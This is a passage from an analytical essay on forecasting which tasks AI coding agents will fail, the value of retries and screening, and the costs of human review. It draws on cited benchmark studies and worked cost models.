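In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which coding tasks agents would solve. They had a language model grade each task on 15 features, such as how easy the result is to verify and how much specialised knowledge the work needs. They also used embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. They estimated each task's difficulty from the grades and embeddings, then combined this estimate with each agent's known ability. This let them predict results on tasks they had not used to fit the model.

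The table gives the AUROC of three kinds of prediction on four coding benchmarks. The last column is an upper limit because that fit includes the results it predicts.

| Benchmark | Agent's average success rate only | With task features | With the results themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| GSO | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

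The first column is based on an agent's average success rate, which is the same for every task and so can't rank them. The scores in that column are above 0.5 only because Ge and colleagues pooled many agents, and strong agents account for more of the successes. A company with one agent would score exactly 0.5 using its average success rate, and would probably score lower using task features than the second column shows.

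Some of the features Ge and colleagues used also come from material that a new job lacks, namely each benchmark's reference solution and tests. Grades based only on the problem statement gave AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.79, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 when the code, solution and tests were included. Most of the predictive information was therefore in the statement, though the other material raised the AUROC by about 0.06 on SWE-bench Verified and GSO.

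A 2026 analysis of METR's tasks tested which features predict success beyond what human completion time already predicts. GPT-5.4 explored each HCAST and RE-Bench task and graded it on about 25 yes-or-no features, such as whether an agent could check its own score with little effort, whether the task was pure software engineering and whether it needed new ideas. The analysis then compared the grades with how much better or worse four recent models did than their success curves predicted. Hardly any feature showed a clear relationship. The only feature to pass the significance test was whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew. It passed narrowly, and on only one of three measures.

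These two results are compatible. Ge and colleagues did not control for how long the tasks take humans, so some of their features may just have identified the longer tasks. The METR analysis had few tasks and coarse grades, and errors in the human times would have obscured any real pattern. The analysis therefore doesn't show that clear specifications and easy checking are unimportant, but it also doesn't give managers a tested checklist for choosing between two jobs of the same length.

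### Results from other models

How other agents did on a task is a much better guide. In another test by Ge and colleagues, the share of other agents that had solved each task predicted a new agent's results with an AUROC of 0.85 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.84 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The prediction used no information about the new agent. Adding an estimate of the new agent's ability raised the figures to 0.93 and 0.92. Each new agent combined a model and software that the researchers had already seen separately, so an entirely new model might be harder to predict.

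Such a record exists for benchmarks and recurring work, but rarely for a new job. If another agent has already completed the job, a second agent is usually unnecessary. A company could still try a cheap model first and use the result to decide whether to run an expensive one. In Nguyen's comparison of two model sizes, a success by the small model was a good sign that the large one would succeed, but the large model also solved 6 of the 21 tasks that the small one did not.

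Failures are also less informative than successes for estimating a task's difficulty. Liu and colleagues left out the cybersecurity tasks that no model had solved, because their method could not reliably estimate how hard those tasks were. If every agent fails a task, we know it is hard for today's agents, but not how far beyond them it is.

### The agent's own forecast

The most convenient predictor would be the agent's own estimate of its chance of success. These estimates are well calibrated if, for example, the agent completes about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance. They discriminate well if the agent gives higher estimates to the tasks it goes on to complete than to those it fails, which AUROC measures. An agent that succeeds on 30% of tasks and gives every task a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates can't be used for screening because they are the same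 for every task.

Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on the customer service tasks of τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. The agents rated their confidence after finishing, so these results apply more to judging completed work than to choosing tasks in advance. Measured calibration also depends on whether the answer keys are correct. An agent that confidently gives a correct answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong, and calibration improved when the researchers removed the faulty τ-bench tasks.

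Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of success before starting a task. On 1,140 short Python tasks, every model overestimated its success rate, but most ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this ranking, although Anthropic's Claude models showed an improving trend.

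The results are weaker on longer work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that often require changes to several files. Before each task, an agent could read the code but not run or change it. It estimated the chance that an agent built on the same model would succeed.

- GPT-5.2-Codex had an AUROC of 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.50 to 0.75.
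- Claude Opus 4.5 had an AUROC of 0.64, with an interval from 0.49 to 0.78.
- Gemini 3 Pro had an AUROC of 0.53. It gave an average estimate of 99% and succeeded on 22% of the tasks.

Asking several models would not have helped. In 87% of cases, all three agreed on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those agreements were correct. Randomness between runs probably doesn't explain the low AUROCs. For Nguyen's small coding agent, whose average success rate was about 20%, the fitted beta distribution puts the highest achievable AUROC at 0.97. Showing the models the finished work didn't improve their forecasts, and AUROCs were slightly lower, though the differences were within the noise.

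An agent's confidence may predict failure better after a few steps of a task than before it starts. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, state its confidence at every step of simple text-based household tasks. When the model always chose its most probable output, it stated exactly 50% on the first step of all 64 tasks, before any feedback, so that answer could not distinguish one task from another. Its average confidence over the first three steps predicted which tasks it would complete with an AUROC of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

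Continuing only the half of the tasks with the highest confidence after three steps raised the success rate from 20% to 36%. That half contained about 90% of all the successes, so this rule would avoid half of the full runs and lose about a tenth of the completed tasks. The agent has to begin every task, so this isn't strictly a screen, but three steps take little compute. Part of the rule's accuracy comes from averaging over several attempts at each task, which a company would also have to pay for.

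The agent was much worse at telling which attempts at the same task would succeed. The AUROC was 0.61, with the lower end of the confidence interval barely above 0.5.

Hathidara also trained the model by rewarding forecasts that matched the final outcome. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but much of this came from the model learning how rarely it succeeds. First-step AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70, so the model could now do some of the ranking before it had any feedback. The success rate on the preferred half of the tasks did not improve. The tasks were simple and the agent was weak, so it is unclear whether the same training would help a frontier agent on real software.

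### Trying the job once

For work that recurs, the agent can simply try it. If it succeeds, the job goes to the agent from then on, and if it fails, the job goes to a person. Two successes in a row on one task have probability E[p²], so

chance of success after one success = E[p²]/m = m + ICC × (1 − m)

In the mixed population, this is 5/6, or 83%, up from 50%. The table shows how much additional trials help. Its middle columns are for the mixed population, where a job has to pass every trial.

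| Trial runs | Jobs that pass every trial | Chance that the next run succeeds | All random | All fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 83% | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 42% | 90% | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 38% | 94% | 50% | 100% |

The first trial brings most of the gain. At GPT-5's estimated ICC of about 0.7, one success on a task near its 50% horizon raises the expected success rate on that task to about 85%. A trial is less informative when failures are closer to random. The counts that Li and colleagues report for DeepSeek-V4-Pro imply that a success was followed by another 71% of the time on easy operations research problems and 29% of the time on hard ones.

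A trial takes one run and one careful check for each job. If a job comes up every week for a year, the trial is about 2% of the work. For a one-off task, the trial run is the whole job. If it succeeds, there is no later run to decide about, and if it fails, the company has already had the failure it wanted to avoid.

Most recurring work falls between these cases, because next month's report uses different data and the next bug is in a different file. A success then says something about similar tasks, but less than it says about the same one. If g is the share of the variance in outcomes that lies between families of similar tasks, a success on one task raises the expected success rate on another in its family from m to

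m + g × (1 − m)

If g is 1/3 in the mixed population, half the population's ICC of 2/3, a success on a similar task raises the expected success rate from 50% to 67%. A success on the same task raises it to 83%. If tasks differ only within families, g is zero and a record on similar tasks doesn't help predict whether the agent will fail a new one.

There is no general estimate of g for agents, although Nguyen and Fithian note that outcomes on METR's tasks show some agreement within task families. A company can estimate g from its own records by checking how often an agent succeeds at both of two different tasks of the same kind. It should define the kinds before looking at the results, because almost any set of failures will seem to have something in common.

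Ge and colleagues tested whether predictions carry over to a new benchmark by fitting their model on three benchmarks and predicting results on the fourth. With the graded features, the AUROC was 0.70 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.74 on GSO, down from 0.74 and 0.78 when the fit included other tasks from the same benchmark. Predictions that used only average success rates fell further, from 0.66 to 0.57 on SWE-bench Pro and from 0.72 to 0.64 on GSO. The main loss therefore seems to come from knowing less about how well each agent does that kind of work, while the features that make a coding task hard carried over fairly well. All four benchmarks involve programming, so these results are weak evidence of how well predictions would carry over from programming to, say, bookkeeping.

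### What wrong decisions cost

A screen makes two kinds of mistake. It can refuse a task that the agent would have done, so a person does the work unnecessarily, or it can accept a task that the agent will fail. Suppose that a success saves S compared with giving the task to a person, and a failure costs F in running costs, checking and repairs. Accepting a task is worthwhile if pS is greater than (1 − p)F, which means

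p > F / (S + F)

The cut-off is a 50% chance of success if a failure does as much harm as a success does good, and 80% if it does four times as much.

Suppose the agent can do 500 of 1,000 tasks from the all-fixed population, and an imperfect screen accepts 80% of the tasks it can do and 30% of those it can't. This corresponds to an AUROC of 0.75, similar to the better results above. The screen accepts 550 tasks, and the agent succeeds at 400 of them. The table gives the total gain compared with having people do everything, in units of what one success saves.

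| Cost of one failure | Accept every task | Use this screen | Perfect screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 375 | 362.5 | 500 |
| 1 | 0 | 250 | 500 |
| 4 | −1,500 | −200 | 500 |

When failures are cheap, the screen does slightly worse than no screen, because the company loses more by refusing 100 tasks the agent would have completed than it saves by stopping 350 the agent would have failed. When failures are expensive, the screen prevents most of the damage, but the company would still do better not to use the agent. A stricter cut-off might make the agent worth using in that case, if it is reliable enough on the top-ranked tasks. Screening of this quality is most useful when a failure costs roughly as much as a success saves.

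Barkan and colleagues ran an experiment with those stakes. They offered models a series of nine programming contracts, each paying $1 for a success and costing $1 for a failure. A model could accept or decline each contract, and it saw the results of those it had accepted. The researchers chose contracts so that each model could do about half of them. Accepting everything would therefore earn nothing on average, and perfect choices would earn 50 cents per contract offered.

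GPT-4.1 stayed highly overconfident, hardly changed how many contracts it accepted, and roughly broke even. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half, and its profits rose. Being more selective let it benefit from its existing ability to tell good contracts from bad ones, which had not improved, whereas declining half the contracts at random would have earned nothing.

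An operator can correct for overconfidence without changing the model by accepting only the tasks with the highest estimated chances of success, even if all the estimates are too high. Kaddour and colleagues found that a simple rescaling of GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates for finished work cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But rescaling doesn't change the order of the tasks, so it can't improve a poor ranking.

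### When the model or the work changes

A new model can make a screen too strict. Many of the jobs that one model always failed may be easy for its successor, but a company that never gives it those jobs will not find out. The ranking of tasks by difficulty may stay valid for longer than the cut-off, since in tests by Ge and colleagues, other agents' results predicted a new agent's successes well. If so, a better model mostly moves the cut-off towards harder tasks. But Ge and colleagues warn that their method treats a model and its software as separate contributions to ability, and that this approach may stop working as developers train models together with specialised software.

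A screen can become too lenient when the work changes. Rabanser and colleagues give the examples of moved databases, changed data formats and updated tool libraries, any of which can make an agent fail at a job it used to do reliably. They recommend repeating tests over time, because an agent's reliability can decline without anyone noticing.

A company can watch for both problems if it keeps checking a sample of accepted jobs and also gives the agent a few refused jobs, chosen at random from those where a failure would do little harm. If the agent fails 20 of these refused jobs in a row, its average success rate on refused jobs is probably below 14%, at 95% confidence, and the company can leave the screen as it is.

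## Where is human review worth its cost under each reading?

If failures are random, any output could be wrong, so a reviewer has to check all of them. Rejected work is easy to redo, though, because the agent can run the task again with the same chance of success as before. If failures are consistent, a reviewer can concentrate on the kinds of task the agent fails. Rerunning a rejected task is then pointless, so a person has to do the work or fix the cause, such as an unclear instruction. Once the cause is fixed, the task won't fail for that reason again.

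### A cost for each way of working

Suppose a person needs 60 minutes to do a task and 10 minutes to review an agent's attempt at it. Assume for now that reviewers make no mistakes and runs cost nothing. The table gives the average human time per task, in minutes, for the three imaginary populations, each with a 50% success rate for single runs. "Handing over" means a person does the task.

| Approach | All random | Mixed | All fixed |
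|---|---|---|---|
| A person does every task | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| One run, then hand over if rejected | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| One retry, then hand over | 30 | 40 | 45 |
| Two retries, then hand over | 25 | 42 | 50 |
| Retry until accepted | 20 | Never ends on a third of tasks | Never ends on half of tasks |
| Best approach if every p is known | 20 | 27 | 30 |

With one run per task, every task takes 10 minutes of review and half of them take another 60 minutes, so the average is 10 + 0.5 × 60 = 40 minutes. Failures affect this figure only through the average success rate, so a company that never retries spends the same time under either reading.

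The three agents take different amounts of human time once failed tasks are retried. The all-random agent needs two attempts per task on average, so a person spends 20 minutes on review and does no other work. For the all-fixed agent, a retry adds 10 minutes of review to half of the tasks and succeeds on none of them, so the average rises to 45 minutes.

The last row shows what a perfect screen would save. In the all-fixed population, the agent does half of the tasks without review and people do the rest, at an average of 30 minutes. In the mixed population, a third of tasks need no review, a third go to people, and the agent retries the remaining third until a reviewer accepts the result. The screen saves nothing for the all-random agent, but that agent still takes the least human time of the three, so random failure is preferable when the work is one-off and review is accurate.

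### When a retry is worth another review

After a rejection, handing the task over costs the person's time, H. Another run costs c for the run and R for the review, and if it fails, the person still has to do the task. If s is the chance that the next run succeeds, the expected cost of retrying once is c + R + (1 − s)H. This is less than H when

sH > R + c

In the example, s has to be above 10/60, or about 17%. The same condition applies to the first run. The chance of success never rises after a failure, so once a retry isn't worthwhile, no later one will be. If an all-random agent is worth using at all, it is worth rerunning until it succeeds, because its chance of success stays the same. An all-fixed agent is never worth rerunning, because it would fail the same task again.

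*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) applies the same comparison during a run. A small model estimates its chance of success as it works and passes the task to a larger one when the expected cost of continuing is higher than that of handing over.

After one failure, the chance that a retry succeeds is s = m(1 − ICC), where m is the average success rate. At m = 0.5, a first retry is worthwhile only if the ICC is below 2/3, which is the mixed population's value. GPT-5's estimated ICC of about 0.7 gives an s of 15% on tasks near its 50% horizon. A retry would then save 9 minutes of work on average but require 10 minutes of review, so it would be worthwhile only if the review took less than 9 minutes.

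Review takes a larger share of the work in some real jobs. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks from 44 occupations. On 220 of these tasks, experts reported needing an average of 404 minutes per task, and graders took an average of 109 minutes to assess a model's version. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, and graders preferred its work to the expert's 39% of the time. If the expert tries GPT-5 once and redoes the task when the result isn't good enough, work goes 1.12 times as fast as without it. If the expert keeps retrying GPT-5 instead, work goes an estimated 1.39 times as fast.

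The higher figure uses a 39% chance of success for every attempt, which assumes that failures are entirely random. The next table gives the speed-up from a single retry at other ICCs.

| ICC | Success after one failure | Speed-up with one retry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 1.21 |
| 0.28 | 28% | 1.12 |
| 0.7 | 12% | 1.01 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.94 |

Above an ICC of about 0.28, retrying takes longer than handing the task to a person after the first failure. At an ICC of 0.7, the retry eliminates nearly all of the gain from using GPT-5.

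Patwardhan and colleagues argue that their formula, if anything, understates the model's benefit, because a professional will adjust the prompt after a failure and get faster at reviewing. That may be so, but a retry with an adjusted prompt is different from one with the same prompt, and can succeed where the other can't. The 39% also counts only clear wins. When other experts rated the severity of GPT-5's losses, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". The table therefore shows how much the ICC matters, but not how much GPT-5 speeds up real work. One could estimate the ICC from the study's data, which include three outputs per task from each model and three graders for each output.

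### Which outputs to review

Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages* that even if every GPT-5 output in GDPval were good enough, 109 minutes of review would limit the speed-up to about 3.6 times. Going faster means reviewing more quickly or leaving some outputs unreviewed.

An unreviewed failure has a cost too. Suppose it takes 600 minutes to put right once someone has relied on it. In the running example, there are then three sensible treatments for a task, depending on p:

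- Below about 17%, a person should do it from the start.
- Between 17% and about 98%, the agent should do it and someone should review the result.
- Above 98%, the expected cost of a failure is less than the cost of a review, so the company can use the output unchecked.

If review isn't possible, the choice is the same as for screening. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) puts the cut-off at 1 minus the ratio of the person's labour cost to the cost of an error, which is 90% here. METR similarly notes that when reliability is critical and results are hard to verify, some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating.

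Every task in the all-random population falls in the range that needs review, but no task in the all-fixed population does if someone knows which tasks the agent always fails. Reviewing the all-fixed population is therefore mostly a way to identify those tasks.

The gain from targeting can be large. Suppose an agent drafts financial briefs, and 3% of them contain a wrong figure. Checking a brief takes 27 minutes, and an error that gets through loses the company 600 minutes. If every brief has a 3% chance of an error, the expected loss is 18 minutes per brief, so the company is better off accepting the loss than checking them all. But suppose all the errors come from one tenth of the briefs, which are wrong 30% of the time. Checking only those takes 2.7 minutes per brief, averaged across all briefs, and can catch every error.

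These costs come from an experiment in which Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review briefs containing nine figures each. The model could look up each figure in the company's accounts, and its instructions set a price for lookups and errors. The true error rate was 30%. No errors got through when the instructions gave that rate, but when they gave 3%, the model checked about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Also telling the model to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped.

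A reviewer who knows only an agent's average success rate is in much the same position. If that average is 97% but the failures are concentrated in certain tasks, the reviewer will check those tasks too little. Lijo tested one AI reviewer with explicit prices, so human reviewers may behave differently.

A clean record can mislead in the same way. To be 95% confident that an error rate is below 4.5%, the break-even point in this experiment, a company needs about 67 correct outputs in a row. If a tenth of all briefs are risky, a mixed sample of 67 contains only about seven risky ones, so the company would have to count correct outputs separately for each kind of work.

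*FinancialAuditBench* (2026) tested agents on preparing audit workpapers and found that failures were concentrated by kind of work. Under a strict scoring standard, the average pass rate was 68% for accounts payable but 4% for accounts receivable. An auditor needs an estimated 6 to 10 hours to prepare an accounts receivable workpaper, so trying an agent first makes sense only if review takes less than 15 to 25 minutes. For accounts payable, review could take more than two and a half hours and still be worthwhile. These pass rates are averages over several models, and they don't show whether the same workpapers of each kind fail every time.

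### Repairs and spot checks on recurring work

Random failure loses its advantage when a job recurs. Suppose a job comes up 50 times and a person needs five hours to fix the cause of a consistent failure, after which the agent always succeeds. The table gives the human time per occurrence, averaged over all 50.

| Agent and approach | Total minutes per job |
|---|---|
| All random: review every output and retry until accepted | 1,000 |
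| All fixed: review once, then people do the jobs that fail | 1,510 |
| All fixed: review once, then repair the jobs that fail and review them again | 165 |

The all-fixed agent needs only one review for a job it can do. Half of the jobs need a repair and a second review, so the average is 10 + 0.5 × (300 + 10) = 165 minutes. With the repair, the all-fixed agent takes less time than the all-random agent from the ninth occasion onwards. Without it, the all-random agent takes less time however often the job recurs. Some causes of failure, such as a skill the model lacks, may be repairable only with a better model.

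Spot checks are also much better at catching consistent failures than random ones. If an agent has a 90% chance of success each time, it will fail a weekly job about five times in 50 weeks. Reviewing five of those weeks at random will catch half a failure on average, and the rest will get through. If the agent fails the job every week, the first check will reveal the problem. Later checks are still useful in case the data or the software changes.

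Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* warns that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably on the other 10% is not acceptable for full automation. But if the agent always fails on the same tenth of the jobs, a company can automate the other nine tenths.

### Why agreement between runs is a poor guide

Running each task twice and reviewing only the tasks on which the two outputs differ works if failed runs go wrong in different ways, since two matching outputs are then probably both right. It doesn't work if failed runs repeat the same mistake, because the wrong outputs then match and go unreviewed.

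Let d be the chance that two failed runs of a task produce the same wrong output, and assume that successful runs always match. The share of matching pairs that are right is

E[p²] / (E[p²] + d × E[(1 − p)²])

In all three imaginary populations, E[p²] equals E[(1 − p)²], so the share of matching pairs that are right is 1/(1 + d), where d is the chance that two failed runs match. If failed runs match 10% of the time, 91% of matching pairs are right. If they match 80% of the time, only 56% are. The value of agreement therefore depends on whether failed runs make the same mistake, not just on whether the agent fails consistently. An agent that runs out of time at a different point on each run fails consistently but leaves different unfinished work. An agent that always misreads an instruction in the same way produces matching wrong outputs.

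*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls the second kind self-consistent errors, meaning that a model's most probable answer is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning as that answer. Rerunning the model and comparing its answers would not flag such an error for review.

Agreement on success and failure is even less informative. In the Princeton tracker, one agent has 16.7% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.80, while another has 79.1% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.81. Someone who saw only the consistency scores would have no reason to review one agent's work more closely than the other's.

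Comparing runs is more useful after a rejection, because failures at the same point suggest a shared cause that someone could repair. Disagreement between runs is also a good reason to review a task, because two conflicting answers can't both be right. But two agent outputs can differ and both be correct, as often happens with code.

### When reviewers miss failures

So far, reviewers have been perfect. Suppose instead that they miss 10% of failures, and that each missed failure costs 300 minutes to put right. The average costs per task become:

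| Approach | All random | Mixed | All fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, then hand over if rejected | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| One retry, then hand over | 48 | 61 | 67 |
| Retry until accepted | 45 | 152 | 205 |

The all-random agent still gains from retries, though less than before. For the other two, a single retry now raises the total above the 60 minutes people would take to do everything.

Retrying until acceptance now ends on every task, but on an impossible task it ends only when the reviewer accepts a wrong output, which takes ten attempts on average. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives the general formula. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong is the chance that an attempt is both wrong and accepted, divided by the chance that it is accepted. For the all-random population, this gives the one wrong pass in 11 mentioned earlier.

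If e is the share of failures that the reviewer misses and C is the cost of each one, a retry is worthwhile when

sH > R + c + (1 − s)e(C − H)

The last term is the extra risk of letting a wrong output through. In this example, it raises the required chance of success from 17% to 40%.

Cheaper review doesn't remove this term. AI reviewers already cost very little. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), 270 reviews of software patches cost about 9 cents each with Anthropic's Opus model and about half a cent each with its smaller Haiku model. But even if review were free, a retry would be worthwhile only when s was above 29% if the reviewer missed 10% of failures. At GPT-5's s of 15%, a retry would be worthwhile only if the reviewer missed fewer than about 4% of failures.

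### When reviewers reject good work

Reviewers also turn down work that others would accept. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) The maintainers did not know which patches came from people, and they accepted only 68% of the human ones.

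METR allowed for this by dividing the agents' scores by 68%. The acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below the score from automatic tests, and about half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon on these tasks fell from about 50 minutes to 8 when measured by acceptance instead of tests. METR warns that the horizons are unstable because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, but considers the large drop robust. A company that relies on tests alone for this kind of work would use many patches that its own developers would reject.

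Inconsistent reviewing can make a consistent agent look partly random. If reviewers reject 32% of the all-fixed agent's good outputs by chance, each task has an acceptance probability of 0.68 or 0, instead of 1 or 0. The average acceptance rate is 34%, and an ICC calculated from the reviewers' decisions is 0.52, although the agent's true ICC is 1.

Good outputs make up 24% of what these reviewers reject. A rerun would pass 16.5% of the time, just short of the 16.7% needed to justify it. That chance comes only from the new review, so a second review of the original output would give the same chance without another run.

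Chance may not explain all of the 32%. Projects' standards may have changed since they accepted the human patches, in which case another maintainer might reject the same patches. But experts in other fields also disagree with each other. In GDPval, two graders agreed 71% of the time.

The maintainers rejected patches for reasons such as poor code quality, damage to other parts of the project and failure to fix the problem. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. If so, one instruction about a project's style might prevent a whole group of rejections, which is how a company would repair a consistent failure. But the maintainers judged only one patch per model for each issue, so we can't tell whether a second patch from the same model would have had the same fault.

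### Slower reviews and paid runs

Reviewing a failed output may take longer than reviewing a good one, especially if the task is hard. If a failed output takes 20 minutes to review instead of 10, the human time needed for the all-random agent rises from 20 minutes to 30 with unlimited retries, and from 40 to 45 with a handover after one run.

The nearest evidence from real work is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 196,212 pull requests from a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI. After that, changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to completion than other changes of similar size by the same author. They also drew about 9% more comments, but no more rounds of revision. The 20% figure includes waiting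 time, so the difference in reviewers' own effort may be larger or smaller.

Fixing rejected work also takes time. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced open-source developers spent an average of 14.9 minutes per issue on fixes after review when they were allowed to use AI, and 9.7 minutes without AI. Lijo calculated these averages from METR's public data, and the difference could be due to chance. METR expects that when agents improve enough to need half as many interventions, their failures will be more complex and each intervention will take more work.

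The cost of a run varies widely. GPT-5's attempts at GDPval tasks cost about 76 cents each. At the company He and colleagues studied, developers spent an average of $856 on Claude Code in April 2026 and opened about 44 pull requests each, or about $19 per pull request. At $100 an hour, that pays for nearly 12 minutes of a developer's time, more than the 10-minute review in the example. Some of the spending will have gone on other work, so the cost per pull request is a rough estimate.

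The table shows how each change affects the lowest chance of success at which a retry is worthwhile.

| Assumption | Lowest worthwhile chance of success |
|---|---|
| Original example | 17% |
| Failed outputs take 20 minutes to review | 29% |
| Each run costs as much as 12 minutes of work | 37% |
| Reviewers miss 10% of failures, at 300 minutes each | 40% |
| All three changes | 60% |

GPT-5's estimated 15% chance of success after a failure is below every figure in the table, so handing over to a person after one rejection looks right for its tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The all-random agent's 50% is above every figure except the last, which includes all three changes. In that case, the agent isn't worth rerunning or even using the first time.

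Retries are easier to justify if, as is plausible, failed outputs are obviously broken and take only two minutes to reject. A retry is then worthwhile when its chance of success is above about 4%, so GPT-5 should get another try. Reliable automatic tests have a similar effect. After one failure on hard operations research problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 11% chance of success would not justify a 10-minute review of an hour's work, but it would easily justify another run if a program could check the plan. The advice against retrying an all-fixed agent holds under all of these assumptions, since s, its chance of succeeding on a retry, is zero.

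### Reviewers are already short of time

Counting a review as 10 minutes of work assumes that a reviewer has 10 minutes to spare. At the company in He and colleagues' study, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from about 19% to 84%.

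When reviewers are this busy, each review delays another one. This matters most for an agent that fails at random, because in the all-random population retrying until acceptance takes two reviews per task, while handing the task to a developer after one rejection takes one. A company with plenty of developers but few reviewers might prefer to hand over even when retrying would use less total time.

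He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, and no sign of extra bug fixes in the two weeks after an AI-written change. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they note that these measures miss many defects. Possible explanations include that the company moved human review away from low-risk changes or that its AI reviewers caught most of the errors.

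Other data suggest that human review becomes less common as automation increases, though the cause is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before these tools were in use.

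Targeted review is still uncommon. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 25% of surveyed developers used AI to decide which changes deserved most attention and 13% used it to choose between pull requests. AI can also make some of the corrections. In FinancialAuditBench, every model raised the average score when it reviewed and fixed completed workpapers, although some individual workpapers got worse.

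No published study seems to report how often people reject an agent's run on a task after rejecting an earlier run by the same agent on that task. Studies of human review measure time, workload or accuracy across different outputs, and studies of repeated runs mostly use automatic tests. The 15% chance of success after a GPT-5 failure also comes from automatic tests. If reviewers reject outputs for faults that the tests ignore, the chance that a second run satisfies the reviewers could be higher or lower than 15%.
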